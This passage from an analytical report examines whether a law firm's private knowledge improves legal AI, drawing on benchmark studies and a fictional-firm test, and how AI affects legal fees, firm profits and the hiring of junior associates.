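Firms can mostly buy the same models, though a few get early access to new ones. The claim that nobody can buy a firm's knowledge is less certain, since three companies want parts of Weil's archive and rivals have hired many of the lawyers who created it. But the argument depends most on whether private knowledge makes AI noticeably better, and for how long.

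### Legal tools against general models

Most published comparisons test products that look up statutes and court rulings rather than a firm's own files. They still show how much a model gains from retrieval.

*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 127 law students. Each student did six tasks, such as writing to a client or analyzing a complaint: two without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview, and two with Vincent AI, a legal product that uses retrieval (Needham, *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI*, 2025). Both tools improved quality on four of the six tasks, by about 10% to 28% for o1-preview and 8% to 15% for Vincent (LawSites, *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve*, 2025). But the work done with o1-preview contained 11 hallucinations, compared with three in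 the work done with Vincent. The students also worked faster, with productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks.

The general model therefore improved the analysis more than retrieval did, though retrieval did more to prevent invented sources. Neither tool improved the quality of the nondisclosure agreement, the only contract the students drafted. That is a little discouraging for Crosby and Kirkland's fund lawyers, but o1-preview dates from 2024 and current models are far stronger.

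Vals AI's *VLAIR* compared three legal research products with ChatGPT on 200 questions about US law in July 2025. Lawyers and law librarians scored the answers without knowing which system wrote them. ChatGPT and the legal products both averaged 80% for accuracy. The legal products scored six points higher for citing good sources, except on questions that needed the latest guidance, where ChatGPT did better because of its web search. At least one of the tested companies is a Vals AI customer. Vendors could also withdraw before publication, so the legal products that remained may have been better than average.

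Thomson Reuters ran a larger test of its own legal AI, which Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) describe in *Thomson*. Thirty-five legal editors wrote roughly 3,000 requests, two-thirds of them legal, and compared pairs of anonymous answers. One answer came from Thomson Reuters' system, which could search its legal databases and Reuters news, and the other from one of five OpenAI and Anthropic models with web search. On legal requests, the editors preferred Thomson Reuters' answer 54% to 64% of the time and the rival's 26% to 33%, depending on the rival. They found Thomson Reuters' answers more complete and more useful, but barely more legally sound.

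The researchers then removed the legal databases and left only the news search. The databases clearly helped on legal requests, where the editors preferred the full system 57% of the time and the reduced one 24%. On general requests, however, the editors slightly preferred the reduced system. *Can Small Models Reason About Legal Documents?* (2026) also found mixed results from retrieval, which helped small models read contracts but hurt their performance on a test about court rulings.

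This is the best evidence that a large, well-kept collection of legal material can beat web search, though Thomson Reuters had an obvious interest in the result. It also undermines part of the case for a firm building its own platform, because Thomson Reuters sells access to its legal databases and any firm can buy that improvement.

### What became of specialized models

A firm could instead train a model on its own knowledge, as Crosby might do with Weil's drafts. Earlier models of this kind quickly became outdated. In March 2023 Bloomberg, the financial data company, introduced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model it had trained from scratch on text that was about half financial. The model beat open models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan compared its scores with those of GPT-4, a general model. On questions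 that required several steps of arithmetic with figures from company reports, GPT-4 got 76% right and BloombergGPT got 43%.

Harvey had a similar experience. It worked with OpenAI on a custom model trained on American case law, and in early tests lawyers preferred that model's answers to GPT-4's 97% of the time. In May 2025, Harvey announced it would add general models from Anthropic and Google to its product. It explained seven models now beat its original system on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test, and that different models did best at different legal tasks. That November, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 91.8% on the test, and Harvey offered the model to its customers.

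Harvey has since resumed training models. In June 2026 it worked with Applied Compute, a company that trains custom models, to train GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with published parameters. Training raised the share of grading criteria the model met on Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark from 85.3% to 91.3%, according to Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* (2026). The trained model scored higher than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. By early July, GLM-5.2, the next general release in the series, met 91.0% of the criteria and Claude Fable 5 met 93.6%, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent tester. Harvey's lead was therefore probably brief, though Artificial Analysis uses its own version of the benchmark, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

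Tests on Chinese law also suggest that a model's age matters more than its specialty. In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), two older legal models averaged 0.37 and 0.45 out of 1 on a test of writing court judgments, while Google's general Gemini 3 Pro Preview averaged 0.75. But a newly trained legal model beat Gemini at identifying the right law, 0.69 to 0.64. In *ChJGBench* (2026), a small but recent legal model was competitive with general models on criminal cases but often did worse than them on civil ones.

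Chen and colleagues estimate that their training gave an open model gains worth up to seven months of progress by the leading developers. The final training run cost less than $450,000, but the whole project cost about $40 million, or 8% of what Kirkland plans to spend. Kirkland could afford that, but it would have to keep paying for new training because the leading developers would make equal gains within about seven months.

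Training can still be worthwhile where general models are weak. Harvey tested AI systems on merger due diligence, the checking of a company's documents for risks before a purchase. One task can involve up to 80 million tokens, the short pieces of text that models read. No off-the-shelf system met more than 43.8% of the criteria, and Harvey reported significant gains from further training.

### Why retrieval is the safer investment

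General models overtake specialized ones because their developers keep improving abilities that every task needs, such as following a long argument or noticing that two clauses conflict. A firm that fine-tuned last year's model doesn't get the improvements made since then.

But a model can't learn from public text that a certain pension fund dropped its demand for a lower fee last March, because nobody published it. The firm will have to supply that fact even to a much better model. With retrieval, the firm keeps its facts outside the model, so it can switch to a better model when one comes out and get more from the same files. Fine-tuning may still be worth adding to teach the model the firm's drafting habits, but the firm would have to repeat it for each new model.

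The software around a model also matters. *Parthenon Law* (2026) describes a system that guides a model through legal work without changing its parameters. On 1,251 tasks from Harvey's benchmark, the system raised the share of criteria met by 13.8 percentage points for a small model, 10.2 for GPT-5.5 and 7.4 for a Claude Sonnet model. The stronger models gained fewer points but also had less room for improvement, and the software eliminated 43% to 50% of each model's failures. Software like this may therefore stay useful for some time, but a firm doesn't need any private knowledge to build it.

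Much of what legal AI still gets wrong has little to do with private knowledge. A firm's old deals will not help much if the model overlooks a deadline in a document it already has. Harvey's main benchmark supplies source documents with each task. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting met 91% of the criteria in the version run by Artificial Analysis, but fully completed only 7.2% of the tasks. A typical task has 57 criteria, and a model must meet all of them to complete it. If a model met each criterion 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete fewer than one such task in a hundred. At 99%, it would complete 56 in a hundred.

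### A test with a fictional law firm

The closest public test of Kirkland's idea uses a fictional law firm. In *LAB*, Pereyra and Grupen (2026) describe how Harvey and the AI company Engram created the firm, Calderwood & Harkness, with 46 clients, 266 matters and 9,288 files. They wrote 250 tasks that an AI can complete only by searching the files, such as finding a precedent or working out what a client usually accepts.

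GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 met only about half of the criteria. They mostly reasoned correctly about the documents they found but stopped searching too soon. Neither model produced a complete answer on tasks that required long lists of matters or documents. These results support Kirkland's decision to keep a structured record of its deals instead of relying on search alone.

In *Recursa*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba then tried to teach an AI system how the fictional firm works without changing the models' parameters. The system first explored the files and wrote a guide to them. It then attempted 150 practice tasks, studied the feedback and wrote down lessons, keeping a lesson only if it corrected mistakes without causing new ones. The table shows how many of 100 new tasks each of two models fully completed at each stage. In the last two rows, the system learned either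 as a single agent or as several agents that each studied a different topic.

| Stage | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 30% | 35% |
| With a guide to the files | 33% | 34% |
| After practice, one agent | 43% | 37% |
| After practice, several agents | 55% | 46% |

The guide reduced searching by about a fifth to a quarter but barely changed the results. Practice improved them much more. In one task, Qwen's model had to find the latest signed merger with a "no-shop" clause, which stops a seller from looking for other buyers. Before practice, it accepted only clauses with that heading and chose a deal from May 2025. Afterward it also looked for clauses headed "Exclusivity" and "No Solicitation", read what they prohibited, and found the right deal, signed that June.

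The test had only 100 tasks, so the 55% score has a margin of error of about ten points. DeepSeek's model had scored 48% one round of practice earlier, so some of the final gain may be luck. The grader was also an AI model. Even so, both models improved on tasks they had never seen, which is good evidence that a system can learn to use a firm's files better.

The practice tasks came with grading criteria, but at Kirkland, senior lawyers would have to write those criteria or correct the system's answers one by one, in hours they could otherwise bill. The firm has made a start by having 250 lawyers describe their work to its engineers.

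The test also cannot show that one firm's files are better than another's. Any experienced merger lawyer could have explained the lesson about headings. Another lesson, to check which department had handled a case before counting it as an intellectual property matter, helps only with that firm's filing system. A rival could run the same process on its own archive and might benefit just as much.

### How much a bigger archive helps

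Kirkland's stronger claim is that its work for over a thousand fund clients gives it more to learn from than any other firm has. How much this helps depends on the question. Suppose Kirkland has negotiated with a certain pension fund 120 times and a rival has done so 30 times, and in each firm's negotiations the fund dropped a particular demand half the time. Kirkland can estimate how often the fund drops the demand to within about 9 percentage points, and the rival to within about 18. Both would tell their clients that the demand is negotiable, so having four times as many records makes little practical difference here.

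The bigger archive is much more valuable for unusual problems. If a problem comes up in one in 200 funds, a firm with records of 1,000 funds has a 99% chance of having seen it before, while a firm with 100 has a 39% chance. Clients are also more willing to pay high rates for help with unusual problems. So Kirkland would probably gain most from using its records on complicated funds, even though it emphasized the engine's speed at routine drafting in its demonstration.

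### How long an advantage could last

Knowledge of deal terms goes out of date. If a quarter of an archive's useful terms expire each year, less than a third will still be current after four years. An active firm learns current terms from every new deal, but a buyer of Weil's archive would get no new Weil deals. This makes Crosby's plan riskier than Kirkland's. Crosby would need to use the archive quickly to win merger work of its own, or use it to teach a model how lawyers negotiate, which changes more slowly than the usual size of a fee.

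Much of the knowledge was also never written down, and Kirkland acknowledges that part of it exists only in the minds of hundreds of lawyers. The firm can interview them and record their corrections. Zhu and colleagues showed that a system can turn feedback into written rules, but they used tasks that had right answers. When a partner decides to concede a point, nobody finds out what would have happened if the partner had refused, so the system has much less to learn from. Kirkland can probably capture what its partners do in common situations, but the judgment that clients value most will stay mainly with the partners.

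Rivals can hire those partners, as Weil's collapse showed. But a partner who leaves remembers his or her own deals, not the thousands that colleagues handled, so a shared system should make a firm less dependent on any one person. The ethics rules reduce this benefit, because the general patterns that are safest to share are also the ones rivals are most likely to know already.

The greatest risk to Kirkland's investment is that better general tools will make its system ordinary. In tests on the fictional law firm, Engram had an AI agent study the firm's files in advance, which raised the share of tasks it fully completed from 21.6% to 31.0%. Less than three months later, Zhu and colleagues got 35.2% from the same model, under the same grading rules, with better search software and no advance study. The two teams' methods differed in other ways, but the result suggests that improvements in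 ordinary software can quickly overtake expensive preparation. Lewallen reported that Latham and Harvey may also sell their fund tool to other firms.

Kirkland's best reply is that only its software would become ordinary. Its organized files, partners' corrections and test questions would keep their value, and a better commercial product could use them too. That is a good reason to spend more on these records than on the software. Saunders thinks the plan could bring a lasting advantage if AI transforms how Kirkland handles complex work from start to finish, but would otherwise be "a very expensive lesson".

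A temporary advantage can be worth paying for. If the engine helps Kirkland win a fund manager as a client in 2027, that manager may stay for its next three funds, long after rivals have caught up. Kirkland's case for a lead of a few years is therefore stronger than its case for a permanent one.

### A test of Kirkland's platform

Kirkland has published no results that would settle whether its own knowledge improves the engine, but it could get them fairly easily. It needs to compare two versions of the engine that use the same model, software and documents from the client's own matter, with only one having access to what the firm has learned from other work, as far as its duties to clients allow. Chen and colleagues did something similar when they removed the legal databases from their system. Comparing the engine with lawyers who have no AI would not be enough, because any good model would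 make them faster.

Whenever an investor sends comments on a fund's terms, Kirkland could randomly assign them to one version. It would record all the time lawyers spent on the response, including corrections, and ask partners to grade it without knowing which version produced the draft. It should also count missed obligations, since a quick answer that overlooks an investor's rights could cost the client more than it saves.

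Suppose a response takes ten hours on average, with a standard deviation of five hours. Kirkland would need about 100 sets of comments for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-hour saving. The firm deals with thousands of investor comments, so it could probably finish such a trial within months.

If the version with Kirkland's knowledge saved two hours and got equal or better grades, the firm would have good evidence that its knowledge improves its AI. It should then repeat the trial with each major new model. A saving that stayed near two hours would support Ballis's plan, while one that fell to 20 minutes would mean general models were making the private knowledge less useful.

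Kirkland could separately test its platform against a commercial product connected to the same files. If the commercial product used them just as well, the firm's knowledge might still prove valuable, but Kirkland would have been wrong to spend so much on its own software.

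## What AI does to fees, profits and junior lawyers

If Kirkland's platform saves its lawyers time, the firm keeps the saving under fixed fees but passes it to clients under hourly billing. Jon Ballis told the Financial Times that Kirkland already used value-based pricing on a number of matters, that the trend would accelerate, and that the firm would "lean into it". He didn't say how much of Kirkland's revenue comes from such matters.

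### A job that falls from 100 hours to 40

In this invented example, a firm charges $1,200 an hour for a 100-hour job, so the client pays $120,000. Each hour costs the firm $400 in salaries, rent and support, which leaves a profit of $80,000. AI then cuts the job to 40 hours. If the firm keeps billing by the hour at the same rate, its profit falls to $32,000. If it charges a fixed fee of $90,000, its profit is $74,000, and the client still saves a quarter of the old price.

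These figures assume the firm stops paying for the 60 hours it no longer needs, but it mostly can't, because associates are on salary. The last two rows of the table show the firm's profit if the freed hours go unused, and if it sells all of them to other clients at $1,200 an hour.

| | Hourly, before AI | Hourly, with AI | Fixed fee, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours on the job | 100 | 40 | 40 |
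| Client pays | $120,000 | $48,000 | $90,000 |
| Profit, counting only the hours worked | $80,000 | $32,000 | $74,000 |
| Profit if the freed hours go to waste | $80,000 | $8,000 | $50,000 |
| Profit if the firm sells the freed hours | $80,000 | $80,000 | $122,000 |

Finding other work for the lawyers adds $72,000, while switching to the fixed fee adds $42,000. A firm with more work than its lawyers can handle could therefore keep billing by the hour and lose nothing. A firm short of work would suffer badly under hourly billing and somewhat less under fixed fees.

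Competition would probably push the fixed fee down. A rival with similar software could charge $60,000 for the job and still earn $44,000. If the fee fell to $48,000, it would bring in no more than hourly billing, and the client would get the whole saving. Kirkland can charge more than that only while clients think its work is better than its rivals' or while rivals need more hours to do the same job.

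The example also leaves out the platform's cost, which averages about $125 million a year if Kirkland spreads the spending over four years. If the firm sells all the freed hours, each $90,000 job earns $42,000 more than before AI, and about 3,000 such jobs a year would cover the cost. At the old price, those jobs would have brought in 3.4% of Kirkland's 2025 revenue. If competition cut the fee to $60,000, covering the cost would take more than 10,000 jobs, or about 12% of revenue by the same measure. If the freed hours went unsold, Kirkland would earn less from each job than before, and the best argument for the platform would be that the firm would have lost the client without it.

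A fixed fee also moves the risk that a job runs long from the client to the firm. If the work in the example took more than 75 hours, the firm would have earned more by billing hourly. A firm that knows how long hundreds of similar jobs took, and why some overran, can set fixed fees with more confidence. Kirkland's records could be very useful for setting fees even if they didn't improve its drafts.

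### What clients want from AI

Some corporate legal chiefs welcomed Kirkland's plan because of what it might do to fees. Enrique Colbert, general counsel of the furniture retailer Wayfair, told Bloomberg Law that it was "a few steps closer to killing the billable hour", and called this exciting. David Morris, chief legal officer of the cybersecurity company Darktrace, said law firms will have to show clients that their AI improves the quality of legal work. Those that succeed will have "a more credible path to value-based billing", which they will need because AI lets them do the same work in fewer billable hours. Timothy Fraser of Toshiba America thought it was too early to know the outcome.

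Colbert's enthusiasm is a little surprising, since the client in the example would pay $48,000 by the hour and $90,000 under the fixed fee. But a firm that bills by the hour has little reason to get the job down to 40 hours, and the client may never find out that it could have. A fixed fee gives the firm that reason, and the client knows the cost in advance. Clients should still be careful about treating a modest discount from last year's bill as a fair price. A legal department that uses AI itself will have a better idea of how long the work should take.

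Clients can also send law firms less work. The Professions Cloud's *Clients Are Doing the AI Math* (2026) summarizes an October report in which Everlaw, a litigation software vendor, found that in-house teams were using AI to rely less on outside lawyers. A firm cannot recover this lost revenue by changing how it charges, because it never gets the work.

So far clients seem to be pressuring firms mostly in ways that predate AI. In the first quarter of 2026 they took longer to pay and pushed for deeper discounts, according to a Wells Fargo survey summarized in the Daily Journal's *Large law firms post strong Q1 gains despite slower collections* (2026).

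### Record rates and profits in 2026

The pressure has not stopped large firms from charging more. Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) shows that the hourly rates clients agreed to pay rose 7.0% in the first quarter from a year earlier. They rose 9.8% at the hundred highest-earning firms and more than 12% at the very largest. Midsize firms raised their rates by 5.3%, a smaller increase than the year before, perhaps to attract clients who wanted to pay less. If so, it wasn't working, because demand for midsize firms grew more slowly than demand for larger ones.

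Hours worked also rose 4.8% and revenue 12.4% in the first half of 2026 at more than 140 firms, including 69 of the top hundred, Wells Fargo found, according to LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026). Revenue per hour therefore rose about 7%. Some of the extra work came from AI, since companies needed legal help to build data centers and raise money for them. That work would shrink if investment in AI slowed, regardless of how AI affected the time lawyers spend on a contract.

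Profits grew even faster, rising 12.9% in the second quarter, the strongest growth since 2021 (Miranda, 2026, *Q2 2026 LFFI analysis*, Thomson Reuters). The revenue figures are somewhat weaker than they look, because firms' unbilled and unpaid work rose 17.7% in the first half of the year and they took 5% longer to collect payment.

These figures help explain why large firms have bought so much AI but changed their pricing so little. They resemble the firm in the bottom row of the table, which sells every freed hour and loses nothing by billing hourly. LawFuel's *BigLaw Spent a Fortune on AI. It Still Bills by the Hour* (2026) reports that spending on knowledge management has grown 37.2% since 2021. Yet about 90% of what clients spend on outside lawyers still goes to hourly bills. LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026) reports that a growing share of work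 in Britain has fixed or value-based fees, but says the billable hour is not dead there.

Firms can also save some time with AI before they lose revenue from hourly billing. They already go unpaid for about 14% of associates' time, so AI can replace those hours first. LawSites' *Legal Tech Spending Surges 9.7% as Firms Race to Integrate AI* (2026) quotes Thomson Reuters calling this a "buffer". On a 100-hour job done by associates, the buffer would cover a saving of roughly 14 hours, so a saving of 60 hours would far exceed it.

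A firm could try to make up the difference by raising its rate. The firm in the example would have to double its rate to earn its old fee from 40 hours of work, which would take about seven and a half years at 9.8% a year. Rate increases can therefore make up for a slow improvement in speed but not a sudden one. Kirkland says its fund engine does in minutes what used to take days. If it works nearly that well on whole jobs, Kirkland will need the value-based pricing that Ballis looks forward to.

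Total hours have kept rising even though almost every large firm uses AI. Either the tools have not saved much time yet, or lawyers have filled the saved time with other work. In another October report, Clio, which sells software for running law firms, found that AI was raising billable hours. This could happen if lawyers take on more clients, examine questions they would once have skipped, or spend the time checking the software's output. Clients would be glad to pay for only some of this work.

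### The tasks that associates stand to lose

AI is most useful for work that firms have traditionally given to their newest lawyers, such as searching for precedent documents, writing first drafts, comparing side letters, reviewing documents for a lawsuit and summarizing a target company's contracts before a merger. A model can now do much of this faster, and a senior lawyer can check the result. Associates keep more of the work that involves dealing with people, such as explaining a risk to a nervous client or working out why the other side has stopped replying.

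Associates have also learned by doing routine work. Suppose a new associate reads 200 supply contracts to find which ones let the supplier cancel if the company changes hands. By the hundredth, she knows the usual clause well enough to notice an odd one. If software gives her only the 12 contracts with unusual clauses, she finishes by lunchtime, but she has little sense of what makes them unusual and would probably not notice if the software had missed a thirteenth.

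A firm could hand most contract and document review to software with little harm to associates' training, if associates still did the part they learn from. They learn far less from the thousandth contract they review than from the fiftieth, and many have spent months on document review that taught them little.

An associate could, for instance, write her own draft before looking at the model's, then explain the differences to a partner. A firm with a good archive could give her the other side's draft from an old deal, ask her to mark it up, then show her what the firm's partners did and how the negotiation ended. Kirkland's platform should be well suited to such exercises, within the limits of client confidentiality. It could also do harm if associates go straight to the partners' answers, because they would get little practice at forming their own.

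Clients used to pay for much of this training without meaning to, because they paid for the hours in which associates learned. If an associate spends 200 hours a year on exercises that the firm cannot bill, and the firm could otherwise have sold those hours at $700 and collected the usual 85.6%, the training costs the firm about $120,000 in lost revenue. Kirkland hired 356 associates straight from law school in 2025, more than any other large US firm, according to SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026). Training a class of that size would cost about $43 million a year.

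Much of that money would benefit other firms. SurePoint, a legal software and data company, found that only about half of the associates whom large firms hired from law school between 2015 and 2022 stayed for three years. A firm can avoid the expense by hiring associates whom a competitor has already trained (lateral hires), but not every firm can do this, because some firm has to train them first.

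### Fewer beginners, more experienced hires

Large firms have already moved some way in that direction. The table shows SurePoint's count of associates hired by the Am Law 200, the two hundred US firms with the highest revenue.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From law school | 9,247 | 7,489 | 7,640 | 7,417 | 7,426 |
| From other firms | 10,400 | 8,941 | 6,476 | 7,000 | 7,852 |

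The high numbers for 2021 reflect a rebound from the pandemic. Since then, hiring from law schools has been flat while the firms' revenue has grown enormously. Lateral hiring rose 12% in 2025.

The National Association for Law Placement (NALP), which tracks graduates' jobs, found that firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer associates from the class of 2025 than from the class before, a 7.5% drop, as Above the Law reported in August 2026. It was the first decline since 2014. The two counts are compatible because SurePoint's group includes many firms with fewer than 500 lawyers, which may have hired more.

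The next class will probably be smaller too. Large firms hire most new lawyers through summer jobs for law students who have finished their second year. The average office took eight of these students in 2025, down from nine in 2024 and ten in 2023, according to the National Jurist's *NALP report*. NALP (2026) reports that 97% of them receive a job offer and about 89% of those with offers accept, so a smaller summer group leads almost directly to fewer new associates a year later.

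The timing of the hiring figures doesn't fit AI well as an explanation. Members of the class of 2025 mostly competed for their summer jobs in 2023, when few law firms used AI for much. Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) makes a similar point about SurePoint's figures and offers other reasons why firms might want fewer beginners: clients dislike paying for them, experienced associates command higher rates, and companies do more of their simple legal work themselves. The article still gives AI some role now. Firms' plans are consistent with the hiring figures. In a survey by Citigroup and Hildebrandt Consulting, most firms said they would prioritize hiring experienced associates over beginners through 2027.

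The same delay means hiring figures will be slow to show any effect AI has. SurePoint reports that many firms now start recruiting on October 1 of a student's first year, almost three years before the student would start full-time work. Such a firm has to guess in 2026 how much junior work AI will leave in 2029. LSAC, the organization behind the law school admission test, suspects that uncertainty about AI is one reason for firms' caution in hiring. A firm that is unsure can hire fewer students now and make up any shortage later with lateral hires.

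### Whether lawyers move to higher work

Law firms usually answer worries about junior jobs by predicting that AI will free lawyers for more demanding work. LawFuel's *Kirkland’s $500 Million AI Bet Isn’t About Speed* (2026) describes a future for Kirkland in which "intelligence lawyers" apply the firm's judgment on a large scale instead of selling hours.

The figures for 2026 give this some support. Associates' hours grew by more than 4% in the second quarter, while equity partners' hours fell. Miranda calculates that at the end of 2025 associates worked 1.55 hours for every hour worked by an equity partner, the highest ratio on record. The previous peak, 1.44 in 2008, came as firms laid people off, whereas this time they were still hiring. The ratio dipped to 1.47 in the first half of 2026, but it usually rises later in the year. If AI were already taking work from associates as a group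 faster than they could find more, their hours should have fallen. The Thomson Reuters Institute concluded in May that AI was so far adding to firms' staff costs, not replacing staff.

But these figures count hours without separating time spent negotiating from time spent correcting a model's footnotes. The ratio also rises when equity partners work less, even if associates' jobs do not change. Miranda leaves open whether the ratio reflects efficiency gains from AI or just a growing dependence on lawyers below the top rank.

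Other evidence suggests that much of the higher-level work is going to people who already know how to do it. Hours worked by non-equity partners grew even faster than associates' hours, according to the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). SurePoint found demand for lateral hires with AI expertise rose 106% in a year. An associate with four years' experience may well get more interesting work because of AI, while a student who would once have been hired for the routine work never gets the job. Average figures for associates would then look healthy for several years, until firms ran short of associates with that much experience.

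Firms could test their claim with their billing records, in which lawyers who bill by the hour describe what they did with each block of time. A firm could compare how first-year associates spent their hours in 2023 and 2026, and report whether the time no longer spent on document review went to negotiations and client meetings or to checking AI output. No large firm appears to have published such a comparison.

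It is too early to tell from Kirkland's figures on new associates and partners how AI will affect its lawyers. The firm recruited its 2025 class of 356 new associates long before it announced the platform. Peacock reported that corporate and fund lawyers made up the largest shares of its new partners in October 2026, so the fund engine had not visibly reduced the need for senior fund lawyers four months after its launch. Those lawyers learned the work before the engine existed. The first associates who could learn fund work with the engine from their first day probably joined Kirkland in the fall of 2026, and it will take several years to see how well they learn it.
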